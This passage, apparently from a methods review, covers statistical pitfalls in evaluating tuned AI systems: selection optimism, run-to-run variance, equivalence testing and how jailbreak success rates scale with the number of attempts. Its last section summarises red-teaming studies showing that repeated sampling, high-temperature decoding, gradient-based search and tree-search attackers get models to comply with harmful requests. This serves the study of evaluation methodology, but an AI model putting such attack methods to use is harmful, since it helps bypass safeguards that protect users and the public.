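SIREN's developers tested it on mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using 11 open-weight models, two tuners and four tuning budgets from 500,000 to 6.5 million tokens. In each of the 176 resulting cases, they asked whether the tuned system was better or worse than the default. Judged by the developers' reference calculation, the best candidate's score gave the right answer in 109 cases and SIREN's estimate in 167, so the two methods disagreed in at least 58 cases, about a third of the total. For Yi-1.5 on mathematics with a budget of 1.5 million tokens, the default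 scored 19.6% and the best candidate 21.4%, an apparent gain, but SIREN's estimate for the tuned system was 19.3%, a slight loss.

Luck explains less of this than the totals suggest. The reference calculation was SIREN's own weighted average, computed on the same results with 100,000 random splits instead of ten, so the two were almost certain to agree. The weights were also nearly equal. The developers set the temperature to 1 and expressed scores as fractions, so if one candidate scored 40% and another 30%, their weights would be 52.5% and 47.5%. Most people would deploy the better candidate and expect about 40%, but SIREN's estimate would be about 35%. At a temperature of 0.1, which the developers used in their simulations, the weights would be 73% and 27%. Much of the difference between the two reports is therefore the real difference between the best candidate and an average one.

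The developers' reanalysis supports the same conclusion. It compared each report with the expected performance of its own deployment rule, which was to deploy the top scorer for the best score and to draw from the weighted shortlist for SIREN. Both reports were then right in 165 of the 176 cases, with average errors of 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for SIREN. The reanalysis drew its "fresh" items from the results already collected, so it could not detect any luck in those results. Even so, it suggests that most of the changed conclusions came from asking about a different deployment rule.

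SIREN's guarantees are also conditional on the finished search. Its interval accounts for variation in the test items but not in the shortlist the tuner produces, whereas θ(B) averages over both. To measure the effect, the developers reran a tuner ten times on the law questions with one model, using two random seeds for each of five sets of development items. The weighted shortlist from a single search scored 0.47 points below the average of the configurations that the ten searches returned. The 95% interval ran from −2.98 to +1.89, too wide to show agreement within the preset 1-point margin. In a separate check with the same model, nested cross-validation with 20 complete searches gave 32.4% and SIREN gave 32.7%. This is encouraging, but the check covered only one task and one budget.

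### How many runs a comparison needs

Results can vary widely from one complete search to another. Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, a study of agent evolution. In agent evolution, a program repeatedly rewrites an agent's prompts, notes or harness and usually keeps the versions that score higher, while the underlying model's weights stay fixed. Each complete search, called a run, produces one finished agent.

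If a team runs a method once and evaluates the finished agent once, the variance of the reported score is

Var(score) = τ² + σ².

The run-to-run variance, τ², measures how much true quality varies between the agents that separate runs produce. The evaluation noise, σ², measures how much one agent's score varies when it attempts the same tasks again. To separate them, Zeng and colleagues ran each method 8 or 16 times on each model and benchmark, and evaluated each finished agent 8 or 16 times. The variance of repeated scores from the same agent gives σ². The variance of the agents' average scores, minus σ²/M, gives τ², where M is the number of evaluations per agent.

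The experiment covered seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, with 1,030 runs. Evaluation noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points, and run-to-run variation had a standard deviation of 0 to 12.3 points. Of 341 pairs of methods or baselines tested on the same model and benchmark, 217 differed by less than one standard deviation of a single-run comparison.

Published leads are often no larger than this. Zeng and colleagues collected 171 results from nine papers on agent evolution and found that the proposed method beat its strongest competitor by a median of 3.4 points. The middle half of the leads fell between 1.2 and 6.6 points. None of the results included a variance estimate, and only six were averages over more than one run. Some gains over unevolved agents were far larger, but an audit traced most of those to flaws in the scoring.

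The number of runs that each method needs is approximately

N = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × (τ² + σ²/M) / Δ²,

where Δ is the true difference that the study should be able to detect. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, z₂ is 0.84. The factor of 2 is there because both methods' averages are uncertain. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the typical standard deviation of a single-run score was 4.1 points. Detecting a difference of 3.4 points with one evaluation per run therefore takes 2 × 2.8² × 4.1² / 3.4², or about 23 runs of each method.

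| Benchmark | Runs for a 1.2-point difference | Runs for 3.4 points | Runs for 6.6 points | Runs for 3.4 points with many evaluations each | Single runs that identify the best of four methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 51% |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 | 33% |

The last column shows how often a results table with one run per method ranks the truly best of four methods first. A random guess would pick the best method 25% of the time, so such a table for Terminal-Bench is weak evidence of which method is best.

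More evaluations per run help most where σ is larger than τ, but when τ is large, more runs are still necessary. The extra evaluations reduce the number of runs needed on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about three, but only halve it on OfficeQA. Needing fewer runs can save a lot of money, because a single evolution run on Terminal-Bench uses about 43 million tokens.

The smallest numbers in the table are optimistic. The formula treats the variances as known, but a team with one run per method cannot estimate τ from its own data. The formula also leaves out variation from the choice of test tasks, because every evaluation on Terminal-Bench used the same 53 tasks. A difference that persists over 23 runs could still disappear on other tasks.

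### How luck builds up during a search

Selection optimism also occurs during a search, where it can affect which candidates the method keeps as well as inflate the final score. An evolving agent goes through many rounds of selection. If a poor candidate gets a lucky score and becomes the current version, later candidates have to beat that score.

Zeng and colleagues re-examined runs of two methods, GEPA and SkillOpt-Lite, on Terminal-Bench. During the search, each method scored its candidates on 18 validation tasks with one attempt per task, so a single task was worth 5.6 points. By the end, the agents' scores had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, depending on the method and model. Zeng and colleagues then rescored every saved version on the same 18 tasks with eight attempts each, and the changes ranged from −3.2 to +0.4 points. Because the tasks were the same, overfitting to them could not explain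 why the gains disappeared. The gains had come from lucky attempts. Separate runs of the same method also diverged in true quality, eventually reaching a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points.

One explanation could be that the candidates were all equally good, so there was no better one to find. To test this, Zeng and colleagues had a model write 100 skills, which are short documents of advice for the agent, and tried each one 16 times on ten new tasks. They estimated that choosing the best skill for each task raised the success rate from 49.2% with one randomly chosen skill to 61.8% with all 100. The same calculation on simulated skills of equal quality reached 58.4%, so luck accounted for most of the rise, but about 3.4 points came from real differences in quality.

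The selection step failed to find those better skills. In a second pool of 100, comparing two skills by one attempt each on a task identified the better one 49.7% of the time. Language-model judges that read the full record of an attempt were right 45% to 49% of the time. This was a harsh test, because a single pass-or-fail result often leaves two skills tied, and real searches usually add up results over several tasks. It also used only one benchmark and one model.

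More careful measurement during the search seems to help. In 16 runs of SkillOpt-Lite, Zeng and colleagues averaged 16 attempts per validation task instead of relying on one. The finished agents' average test score rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The average is the safer figure because the best score was selected from 16 agents. Each validation step required 16 times as many attempts. A tuned-baseline control should count these in the tuning budget and let the baseline use the same budget for either more candidates or more careful scoring.

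### A good program or a good idea?

A method can also be coded in different ways, and some versions may work better than others. Ning and colleagues studied this in automated research, where AI agents write programs to test ideas and pursue the ones that score best. They wrote down four ideas for improving a standard classifier on tables of data, such as removing some input columns. For each idea on each of 18 classification tasks, agents wrote five programs for selection and 12 more for comparison. The researchers selected the idea whose five programs had the highest average score on development data, and kept its best program. They then scored that program and the idea's 12 comparison programs on separate final data.

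They repeated this separately with programs written by a restricted process with at most four model calls and by a coding agent that could read and edit files. The table shows average gains over the unmodified classifier, in accuracy points, including penalties for programs that failed or departed from the idea.

| What they measured | Restricted process | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Selected program on development data | 0.72 | 1.48 |
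| Selected program on final data | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Fresh programs for the same idea on final data | 0.10 | 0.35 |

Moving the selected program to final data reduced the gain by 0.24 points for the restricted process and 0.68 for the coding agent. Part of that loss is selection optimism, though the two sets of data also differed and the final models trained on more examples. Replacing the selected program with fresh ones reduced the gain by another 0.38 and 0.45 points. This second loss is different because the selected program did perform better on the final data, but its advantage was specific to that piece of code, and someone who implemented the idea again would not get it on average. The total loss from development data to fresh programs was 0.61 points for the restricted process and 1.12 for the coding agent, about three-quarters or more of the original gain.

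A few tasks produced most of the second loss. The median task lost only 0.03 points with the restricted process and 0.02 with the coding agent. When Ning and colleagues counted only programs that a model had judged faithful to the idea, dropping one task reduced the coding agent's loss from 0.33 to 0.01. In their main tests, they also found no clear evidence that averaging several programs per idea helps choose a better idea than using one program each. The size of the effect elsewhere is therefore hard to predict from these 18 tasks.

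The distinction still matters when a baseline has no published code, as with three of the defences that Brugere and colleagues tested. The new method's inventors have selected and improved their own program, while the baseline is a new implementation of someone else's idea. Giving both methods the same number of tuning trials does not correct for this. Writing several versions of the baseline and choosing among them on development data would make the comparison fairer, as long as the final scores come from items not used before.

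## How can one show that a tuned baseline does as well as a new method?

Suppose a new red-teaming method and a tuned baseline are given the same tuning budget and attack the same held-out goals. The new method comes out 1 point ahead, with a standard error of 2 points. A conventional significance test calculates how often chance would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, if the two were equally good. That probability, the p-value, is 62% here, so the gap is not significant. But the same result would be unsurprising if the new method were really 3 points better, so it cannot show that the methods are equally good.

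If finding no significant difference counts as showing equality, almost any two methods will pass as equal in a small enough study. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, re-examined 15 findings of "no effect" that a large cancer biology project had tried to reproduce. The project counted a reproduction as successful if neither the original study nor the new one found a significant effect, and 11 of the 15 succeeded. When Pawel and colleagues instead required both studies to rule out effects larger than 0.74 standard deviations, a generous limit, only four of the 15 passed and the rest were inconclusive.

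Medical researchers often make this mistake too. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review by Greene and colleagues of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that studied or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence because a test for a difference was non-significant. The researchers set a limit for equivalence in advance and used a suitable test in only 23%.

### Two one-sided tests

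Data cannot show that a difference is exactly zero, but they can show that it is smaller than a chosen amount. The standard procedure is two one-sided tests (TOST), which drug researchers developed and Lakens (2017) set out for psychologists in *Equivalence Tests*. It starts from the assumption that the methods differ by a meaningful amount, which the data must refute.

Let δ be the true difference (new method minus baseline) and Δ the equivalence margin. TOST has two null hypotheses:

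- δ ≤ −Δ: the baseline is better by at least the margin.
- δ ≥ Δ: the new method is better by at least the margin.

If d is the observed difference and SE its standard error, the two test statistics are

z(lower) = (d + Δ)/SE and z(upper) = (d − Δ)/SE.

At the usual 5% level, the experimenter rejects the first hypothesis if z(lower) is at least 1.645 and the second if z(upper) is at most −1.645. Small samples need a larger cutoff from the t-distribution. The experimenter can claim equivalence only after rejecting both hypotheses, and so reports the larger of the two p-values.

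An easier way to do the same test is to calculate the 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −Δ and Δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate in one direction. The overall error rate is still at most 5%, since the two null hypotheses cannot both be true.

In the example, the 90% interval is 1 ± 1.645 × 2, or −2.3 to 4.3. This fits within a margin of 5 points but not one of 3.

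| Margin | Lower test | Upper test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | (1 + 5)/2 = 3.0, p = 0.001 | (1 − 5)/2 = −2.0, p = 0.023 | Equivalent |
| 3 points | (1 + 3)/2 = 2.0, p = 0.023 | (1 − 3)/2 = −1.0, p = 0.159 | Undecided |

Running a conventional test for a difference alongside TOST gives four possible outcomes. The invented results below all use a margin of 3 points.

| Difference (standard error) | 90% interval | 95% interval | Outcome |
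|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (1.0) | −1.1 to 2.1 | −1.5 to 2.5 | Equivalent, with no difference detected |
| 1.2 (0.4) | 0.5 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 2.0 | A real difference, but too small to matter |
| 6.0 (2.0) | 2.7 to 9.3 | 2.1 to 9.9 | A real difference, possibly large enough to matter |
| 1.0 (2.0) | −2.3 to 4.3 | −2.9 to 4.9 | Undecided |

The second outcome tends to occur in large studies, which can detect tiny differences. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) point out in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* that this outcome is not contradictory, because a difference can be statistically significant and still have no practical importance. In the third row, the new method is better, but its lead could be slightly under 3 points. The whole interval would have to lie above 3 to show that the lead matters.

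### Equivalence, non-inferiority and superiority

A superiority test checks whether one method is better than the other, while an equivalence test checks whether the difference between them, in either direction, is smaller than the margin. A non-inferiority test checks only that the new method does not beat the baseline by the margin or more, so the baseline may be ahead by any amount. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* describes it as a one-sided equivalence test that needs fewer participants.

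Suppose the baseline finishes 4 points ahead with a standard error of 2.5. The 90% interval for the new method's lead then runs from −8.1 to 0.1. This interval doesn't establish that the methods are equivalent within a margin of 3 points, because the baseline might be 8 points better. It also doesn't establish that the baseline is superior, because it includes zero. But the baseline is clearly non-inferior at that margin, which is enough to reject the claim that the new method is better by a worthwhile amount.

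Non-inferiority is therefore the natural test for most tuned-baseline controls. Equivalence is more suitable when a change in either direction would be a problem. For example, a developer who replaces an expensive judge with a cheap one needs scores that are neither higher nor lower than before. The experimenter has to choose the test before seeing the results, because otherwise they can pick whichever test the results pass.

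### How many items does a test need?

If two methods face separate sets of items and their true difference is zero, the number of items for each method is

n = 2σ² × (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2))² / Δ².

σ is the standard deviation of a single item's score, α is the error rate and 1 − β is the power, the chance that the study establishes equivalence. The formula has β/2 because the estimate can miss on either side, so 80% power leaves a 10% chance of missing on each. With α at 5% and power at 80%, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282.

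A pass-or-fail score has a standard deviation of about 50 points when the success rate is near 50%. An equivalence test with a margin of 5 points then needs 2 × 50² × 2.926² / 5², or about 1,713 items per method. A non-inferiority test needs about 1,237, because it can fail on only one side. Both figures assume that the methods are exactly equal. If the new method is actually 2 points better, an equivalence test with the same margin needs about 3,435 items per method, because the true difference is only 3 points from the limit.

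The 200 separate goals per method in the earlier red-teaming example would be far too few to show that the two methods do equally well. Even if their scores were identical, the 90% interval for the difference would extend about 8.2 points either side of zero.

Testing both methods on the same items can save a lot. An item on which both succeed or both fail contributes nothing to the difference, so only disagreements add noise. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, show that when the true difference is zero, the variance of the measured difference is f/n, where f is the share of items on which the two results disagree. The required number of items becomes

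n = f × (z(1−α) + z(1−β/2))² / Δ².

| Margin | 10% disagreement | 30% disagreement | 50% disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 343 | 1,028 | 1,713 |
| 3 points | 952 | 2,855 | 4,758 |
| 2 points | 2,141 | 6,423 | 10,705 |
| 1 point | 8,564 | 25,692 | 42,820 |

Kübler and colleagues give 10% as a typical disagreement rate between a language model and a compressed copy of it. At that rate, pairing reduces the number of items needed to a fifth. Two unrelated methods that each succeed half the time disagree on 50% of items, and pairing then has no advantage except the convenience of using one set of items. The disagreement rate f between red-teaming attacks could fall anywhere between these two values, so a small pilot study is the best way to estimate it.

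The number of items needed depends more on how often the two models disagree than on how hard the items are. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 comparisons between models and their compressed versions. The typical disagreement rate was 14% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 4.8% on GPQA, which has harder science questions. A test on MMLU therefore needs about three times as many items as one on GPQA. The formula behind Singh's tables of required sample sizes uses z(1−β) where it should use z(1−β/2), so the listed sizes give about 60% power instead of 80% and need to be multiplied by about 1.39.

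Two systems with equal average scores may not be interchangeable, because they can succeed on different items. In 145 of Singh's comparisons the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. Similarly, two attacks with equivalent success rates could succeed on different goals, which would be a reason to run both.

### Choosing a margin

The margin defines what "as good" means, and researchers cannot choose it from statistics alone. Tomek and colleagues suggest basing it on how the result will be used, for example on the smallest effect that would change clinical practice. In red teaming, this would be the smallest lead that would make a developer switch methods. Cost can often determine that lead. If the new method costs more, and spending the extra money on baseline attempts would raise the baseline's success rate by 4 points, a lead of less than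 4 points has no practical value.

One can also set the non-inferiority margin as a fraction of a known gain. *Efficacy and safety of 0.6% sodium alginate solution in endoscopic submucosal dissection* reports a trial of a fluid that surgeons inject beneath a growth before removing it. The researchers knew that the standard fluid had worked in 90.3% of cases and plain saline in 56.7%, so they set the margin at half the difference, 16.8 points. A new fluid that passed would probably retain at least half of the standard fluid's advantage over saline.

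For a tuned-baseline control, the known gain could be the one the new method's inventors reported. If they reported 18 points, a baseline that passes with a margin of 4.5 has eliminated at least three-quarters of the claimed gain. But selection optimism may have inflated the reported gain, and a margin set as a fraction of it would then be too easy to meet. Medical trials face a similar problem. According to *Equivalence and noninferiority trials*, the margin should be smaller than the lower 95% confidence limit of the standard treatment's benefit over a placebo, because otherwise a treatment that does nothing might pass. Similarly, if an established attack beats unmodified requests by as little as 6 points, a margin of 8 could classify unmodified requests as equivalent to the attack.

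Some researchers base the margin on how much scores vary. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and less than the typical disagreement between human raters. It also gives results for margins of 5 and 7. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), on whether a language model can replace a human annotator, sets the margin at a fraction of the variation among the human annotators. This is realistic in that nobody expects a model to match people more closely than they match each other, but careless annotators vary more and so make the test easier for the model to pass. A difference in average scores can also matter even when it is much smaller than raters' disagreement about single items.

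When there is no other basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough data to test. With 100 observations per group and 80% power, that effect is 0.414 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points for a pass-or-fail score near 50%. Readers can see from this margin how little the study can rule out, but few would consider a 21-point difference negligible.

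Lakens also describes a rule for retesting a published claim: set the limit at the effect that the original study had only a 33% chance of detecting. For an original study with 200 separate goals per method and success rates near 50%, the limit is about 7.6 points, and the retest needs roughly 2.5 times as many goals as the original. If the baseline passes, the result shows that the original study was too small to detect the remaining difference reliably. This is a serious criticism of that study, but the difference may still be important.

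### Why the margin has to come first

An experimenter who chooses the equivalence margin after seeing the confidence interval can always pick one wide enough to contain it. In the opening example, they could announce equivalence within 4.5 points, but the 5% error rate would no longer hold. They can still report that the data rule out differences of 4.3 points or more, as long as they don't present that limit as a margin chosen in advance. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) follows this practice and calls such limits "exclusion bounds". It treats one of its repeat experiments as inconclusive because the experiment could rule out only effects above 0.427 standard deviations.

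An equivalence margin can be too wide for the question even if it was chosen before seeing the data. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested whether a manipulation meant to change a model's preferences affected its accuracy. The researchers established equivalence within 5 points, but 5 points was also the threshold for the effect they wanted to exclude. They acknowledge that the equivalence result is compatible with such an effect, and rely more on another experiment, in which the difference was 0.9 points.

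Developers of compressed models rarely state a margin. Singh audited 16 published claims that a compressed model was equivalent to its original and found none with a margin declared in advance. None came with item-by-item results for the tasks in question, so readers could not run a paired test themselves.

### Repeated attempts and repeated tuning runs

The sample-size formulas assume that every observation is independent. Ten attempts at one goal are not, because a goal that is easy on the first attempt is probably easy on the next nine. If the differences between the methods have a correlation of ρ across k attempts at the same goal, N attempts carry as much information as

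N / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 200 goals, ten attempts each and a correlation of 0.5, the 2,000 attempts are worth about 364. Even unlimited attempts at those goals would be worth no more than 400. An analysis that treated all 2,000 as independent would produce an interval less than half as wide as it should be, and could easily declare equivalence by mistake.

A simple solution is to average the attempts at each goal and treat each average as one observation. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, did this with programs that judged, second by second, whether a mouse was visible on video. The test set had 20,343 examples, but they came from 176 combinations of a mouse and a short clip. Williams averaged the scores within each combination and analysed the 176 averages.

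Tuning runs add a second level of clustering, because separate runs of the same search vary in quality. A claim about the methods in general therefore needs several complete runs of each, with each run counted as one observation. The sample-size formula still applies if σ is the standard deviation between runs. Zeng and colleagues measured a single-run standard deviation of 4.1 points on Terminal-Bench. With that much variation, showing equivalence within 3.4 points takes about 25 runs per method, compared with 23 to detect a difference of that size.

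Singh's experiments show how misleading a single run can be. Two popular compression techniques, GPTQ and AWQ, each use a sample of text to decide how to round a model's weights. Singh ran both on the same five samples, for eight combinations of model and benchmark. In five of the eight combinations, the better technique depended on the sample.

*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) reports a test similar to a tuned-baseline test. It compared two probes, which are small models trained to read information from a larger model's internal activity. One was a neural network and the other a simple linear formula, with matched settings. The paper averaged results across random seeds within each of ten larger models, then applied the TOST equivalence test to the ten averages. With ten observations, the 90% interval extends 0.58 standard deviations either side of the mean.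 With three, it extends 1.69, because the average is less precise and the t-distribution gives a larger multiplier. The main equivalence test in *The Deterministic Horizon* had only three runs per condition, so it could pass only if those runs gave very similar results.

### The Bayesian alternative

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that two methods are equivalent, which a confidence interval does not. The analyst first chooses a prior, a distribution that describes which differences were plausible before the experiment, and combines it with the data to get a posterior distribution for the true difference. The analyst then marks out a region of practical equivalence, the Bayesian counterpart of the range from −Δ to Δ, and calculates how much of the posterior falls inside it. Williams recommends declaring the methods equivalent if at least 95% of the posterior is inside the region,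 declaring one better if at least 95% is beyond the region on the side that favors it, and otherwise making no decision.

With a prior that favours no particular difference, the probability that the true difference is less than 5 points is 97.6% in the opening example. For a margin of 3 points it is 82%, with a 16% probability that the new method is better by more than 3 points and a 2% probability that the baseline is. The conclusions match those of TOST, but a developer learns more from "82%" than from "undecided". The 95% rule is also slightly stricter than TOST, because it limits the total probability outside the margin to 5%, whereas TOST allows up to 5% on each side.

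Williams gives a real example in which a conventional test would mislead. Logistic regression and a neural network had almost the same average score on the mouse videos, and the test gave a p-value of 0.38, which many people would report as no difference. But the comparison was undecided, because only 66% of the posterior was inside the region of practical equivalence and 33% favoured logistic regression.

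The margin needs as much care as in TOST. For pass-or-fail results, Williams applies the region to the share of disagreements that each system wins, and treats the systems as equivalent if that share is between about 45% and 55%. The accuracy difference this allows depends on how often the systems disagree. On 1,000 pairs of sentences mixing Danish and English, two systems disagreed 357 times, so the region covered differences of up to about 3.6 points. With 100 disagreements, it would have covered differences of up to only 1 point. Setting the margin in accuracy points avoids this dependence on the number of disagreements.

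Some researchers use Bayes factors instead. A Bayes factor measures how much the data favour a difference of exactly zero over some spread of possible differences. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, therefore treats it as a test for the absence of any effect, whereas equivalence tests are for the absence of a meaningful one. A tuned-baseline control seldom needs to show exact equality, and with enough data a Bayes factor would count against equality even if the new method led by only a tenth of a point. The result also depends on the chosen spread, which is as debatable as the margin in an equivalence test.

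### An equivalence test of truncated log-probabilities

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to language models. The first concerns log-probabilities, which record the probability a model assigned to each token it could have written. Developers use them to measure a model's confidence, but OpenAI's service returns them for only the top 20 of more than 200,000 tokens. *When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck* tests whether the missing log-probabilities matter for multiple-choice questions. It measures calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right, and uses a margin of 0.02, fixed in advance.

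Sneiderman (2026), in *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, evidently describes the same experiment. Sneiderman ran four models on rented hardware that could return about 99,000 log-probabilities per token, cut the lists to various lengths and recalculated the calibration error each time. All four models passed the equivalence test. The largest change was 0.00006, less than a three-hundredth of the margin, so almost any reasonable margin would have given the same result. This is also expected in theory, because truncation can affect the confidence only through the probability of answer letters missing from the list. The result does not extend to free text, where the 20-token limit removed more than 1% of the total probability for about one token in five.

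The same procedure was inconclusive for three other pairs of conditions, which the study compared on 198 difficult science questions with a margin of 0.015 on another accuracy measure, the Brier score. For one pair, which differed in temperature (the setting that controls randomness), the interval excluded zero, so there was probably a real difference, but its importance was unknown. The choice of formula for combining several tokens' probabilities into one confidence score clearly mattered, changing the calibration error by 0.15 to 0.29. With a conventional test, the harmless truncation and the three inconclusive comparisons might have looked similar, as mostly non-significant results.

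### A paired test for damage to a model

Kübler and colleagues developed a test for the related problem of whether compressing a model or running it on different software has made it worse. They count the questions that only the original model gets right and those that only the modified one gets right. If the modification did no harm, each of these questions is equally likely to fall in either group. The test calculates how often chance alone would then produce a split at least as unfavourable to the modified model.

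Most of their experiments used a suite of 25,282 questions, or 20,282 for the largest model. Rerunning a model changed whether its answer was right on 1.3% of questions, and switching software or hardware did so on up to 2.8%. The test correctly detected no damage in any of these cases, but it did detect damage in several compressed models whose average accuracy had fallen by less than 1 point.

This is a test for a difference, so passing it does not show that a model is equivalent. Singh makes this criticism, and Kübler and colleagues warn that a model that barely passes may still have lost some accuracy. They also published standard errors, which make an equivalence check possible. They set no margin, so the one-point margin below is only an illustration.

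| Model and compression | Accuracy lost, in points | p-value for damage | 90% interval for the loss | At a margin of 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, 8-bit weights and activations | −0.04 | 0.60 | −0.35 to 0.27 | Equivalent |
| Llama 70B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.29 | 0.025 | 0.06 to 0.52 | Worse, but equivalent |
| Llama 8B, 8-bit attention and cache | 0.79 | 0.00002 | 0.48 to 1.10 | Worse, perhaps by enough to matter |
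| Llama 8B, 4-bit weights | 1.73 | below 0.00001 | 1.37 to 2.09 | Worse by more than the margin |

An earlier rule of thumb treated any loss of up to 2 points as negligible. All four models would satisfy it, although the last model's interval extends slightly above 2.

These are averages over several benchmarks, which can hide a loss on one of them. Another version of the 8-billion-parameter model, with 8-bit weights only, lost 0.11 points overall, and its 90% interval of −0.10 to 0.32 is well inside the margin. But two further tests by Kübler and colleagues, which examine each benchmark separately before combining the evidence, gave p-values of about 0.013. If a loss on any single benchmark would matter, each benchmark needs its own margin and enough questions to test it.

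## Do red-teaming methods still differ when they get the same number of attempts?

An attack usually counts as successful on a goal if any of its attempts works, so its attack success rate can only rise with more attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᴷ. The probability of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ.

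| Chance per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32% |
| 1% | 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In practice p differs from goal to goal, and its average is not enough to predict the success rate over many attempts. Suppose 20% of single attempts succeed against each of two models. Against the first, every goal has a 20% chance of success per attempt, so 50 attempts per goal will achieve almost all the goals. Against the second, attempts always succeed on a fifth of the goals and never on the rest, so the success rate stays at 20% however many attempts the attacker makes.

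Real models show a milder version of this. In *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) tested two small models with a gradient-based attack, which uses a model's weights to search for text that makes it comply. With one response per request, the attack succeeded on 20% of requests to Gemma 3 1B and 37% to Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 responses, it succeeded on 87% and 79%, so Gemma went from looking safer than Llama to looking less safe.

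Success also grows more slowly when p differs between goals. If p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share of goals still unbroken after K attempts would average 1/(K + 1), and halving it would take about twice as many attempts. If every goal had the same p, each extra attempt would remove the same fraction of the remaining failures, so failures would fall much faster. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report both patterns, with slow polynomial growth in success when they only sampled more responses and exponential growth when they added attack text to the prompt.

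### 392 attempts against one

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a published comparison in which one attack got 392 attempts per request and the other got one. Huang and colleagues reported that their attack, which samples responses under many generation settings, succeeded on 89% of requests to a Llama 2 model, against 31% for a gradient-based attack. Their attack drew eight responses at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success per attempt is enough for a 98% chance of at least one success, so the 58-point gap is weak evidence of which attack is better.

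The gradient-based attack had fewer attempts but probably used more computation. It ran 500 optimisation steps before producing its one response. Beyer and colleagues estimate that each such step takes about as much computation as sampling 92 responses, so 500 steps would take as much as sampling roughly 46,000. For a fairer comparison, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest sampling one response to each of 392 of the 500 prompts that the attack produces along the way, which would need little extra optimisation.

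They also tested Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the generation settings themselves made the models more vulnerable. Using two Llama 2 models and the same 100 requests, they sampled 49 responses per request at every setting. The success rate for a single attempt stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the rate for 49 attempts rose steadily with randomness. More randomness lowered the chance of success on many requests but gave a small chance to others that had practically none before. Over 49 attempts, many of those small chances became successes, so the settings helped only when combined with many attempts.

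### Repeating the unmodified request

The simplest baseline for any attack is to send the plain request repeatedly. A large study by Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks with about 50 attempts per request, but sent the unmodified requests only once. Those single attempts succeeded on 31% of requests to Llama 2 7B. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unmodified request 50 times at a high-randomness setting, the success rate reached 83%. The best attack in the original study had scored 88%, and most of the others had scored below 60%.

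The last 5 points mean little, because the two figures came from different judges. The requests were also a weak test. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in a category on political activities and judged that one clearly asked for something OpenAI's policy forbids, seven were borderline and two were harmless. Models will answer many such requests without any attack, so every method scores well. The 83% therefore shows that the original study had not established an advantage over repetition alone, but a sophisticated attack could still have one on requests that models firmly refuse.

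Chouldechova and colleagues set out two conditions that together make a comparison of attack success rates meaningful. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the underlying quantities are worth comparing. Comparing a rate for 392 attempts with a rate for one attempt fails this condition, as would comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one. The second, measurement validity, is that each reported rate accurately measures its underlying quantity. This fails if the requests are not harmful, or if the judge makes more mistakes on one attack's responses than on another's. Testing more requests solves neither problem. Readers often cannot check the first condition, because many papers define their success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code.

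### Eleven attacks with equal target calls

The comparison by He and colleagues removes the difference in attempts. They stopped each attack at its first success and recorded the share of requests on which it had succeeded within each number of calls to the target model, up to 100. Seven of the eleven attacks use an attacker model, three work through a short list of fixed templates, and one, repeated sampling, sends randomly altered copies of the request.

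The ranking depended on the number of calls allowed. Tree search, one of the model-driven attacks, develops several lines of attack at once and drops the weak ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for repeated sampling. Within 100 calls, repeated sampling succeeded on 96.0% and tree search on 91.5%.

With 200 requests, the early lead of 17 points is too large to be chance, but the late lead of 4.5 points is less certain. The 95% interval for the late lead would run from about −0.4 to 9.4 points if the two attacks failed on entirely different requests, and from 1.6 to 7.4 if their failures overlapped as much as possible. Neither interval covers the variation from rerunning the attacks, which He and colleagues did not measure.

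The same crossing appears in averages over five target models on a second set of 100 requests. In the table, the rewriting attack uses an attacker model to reword the request before sending it, and the refinement attack uses an attacker model that revises its prompt after each response.

| Target calls allowed | Rewriting | Tree search | Repeated sampling | Refinement |
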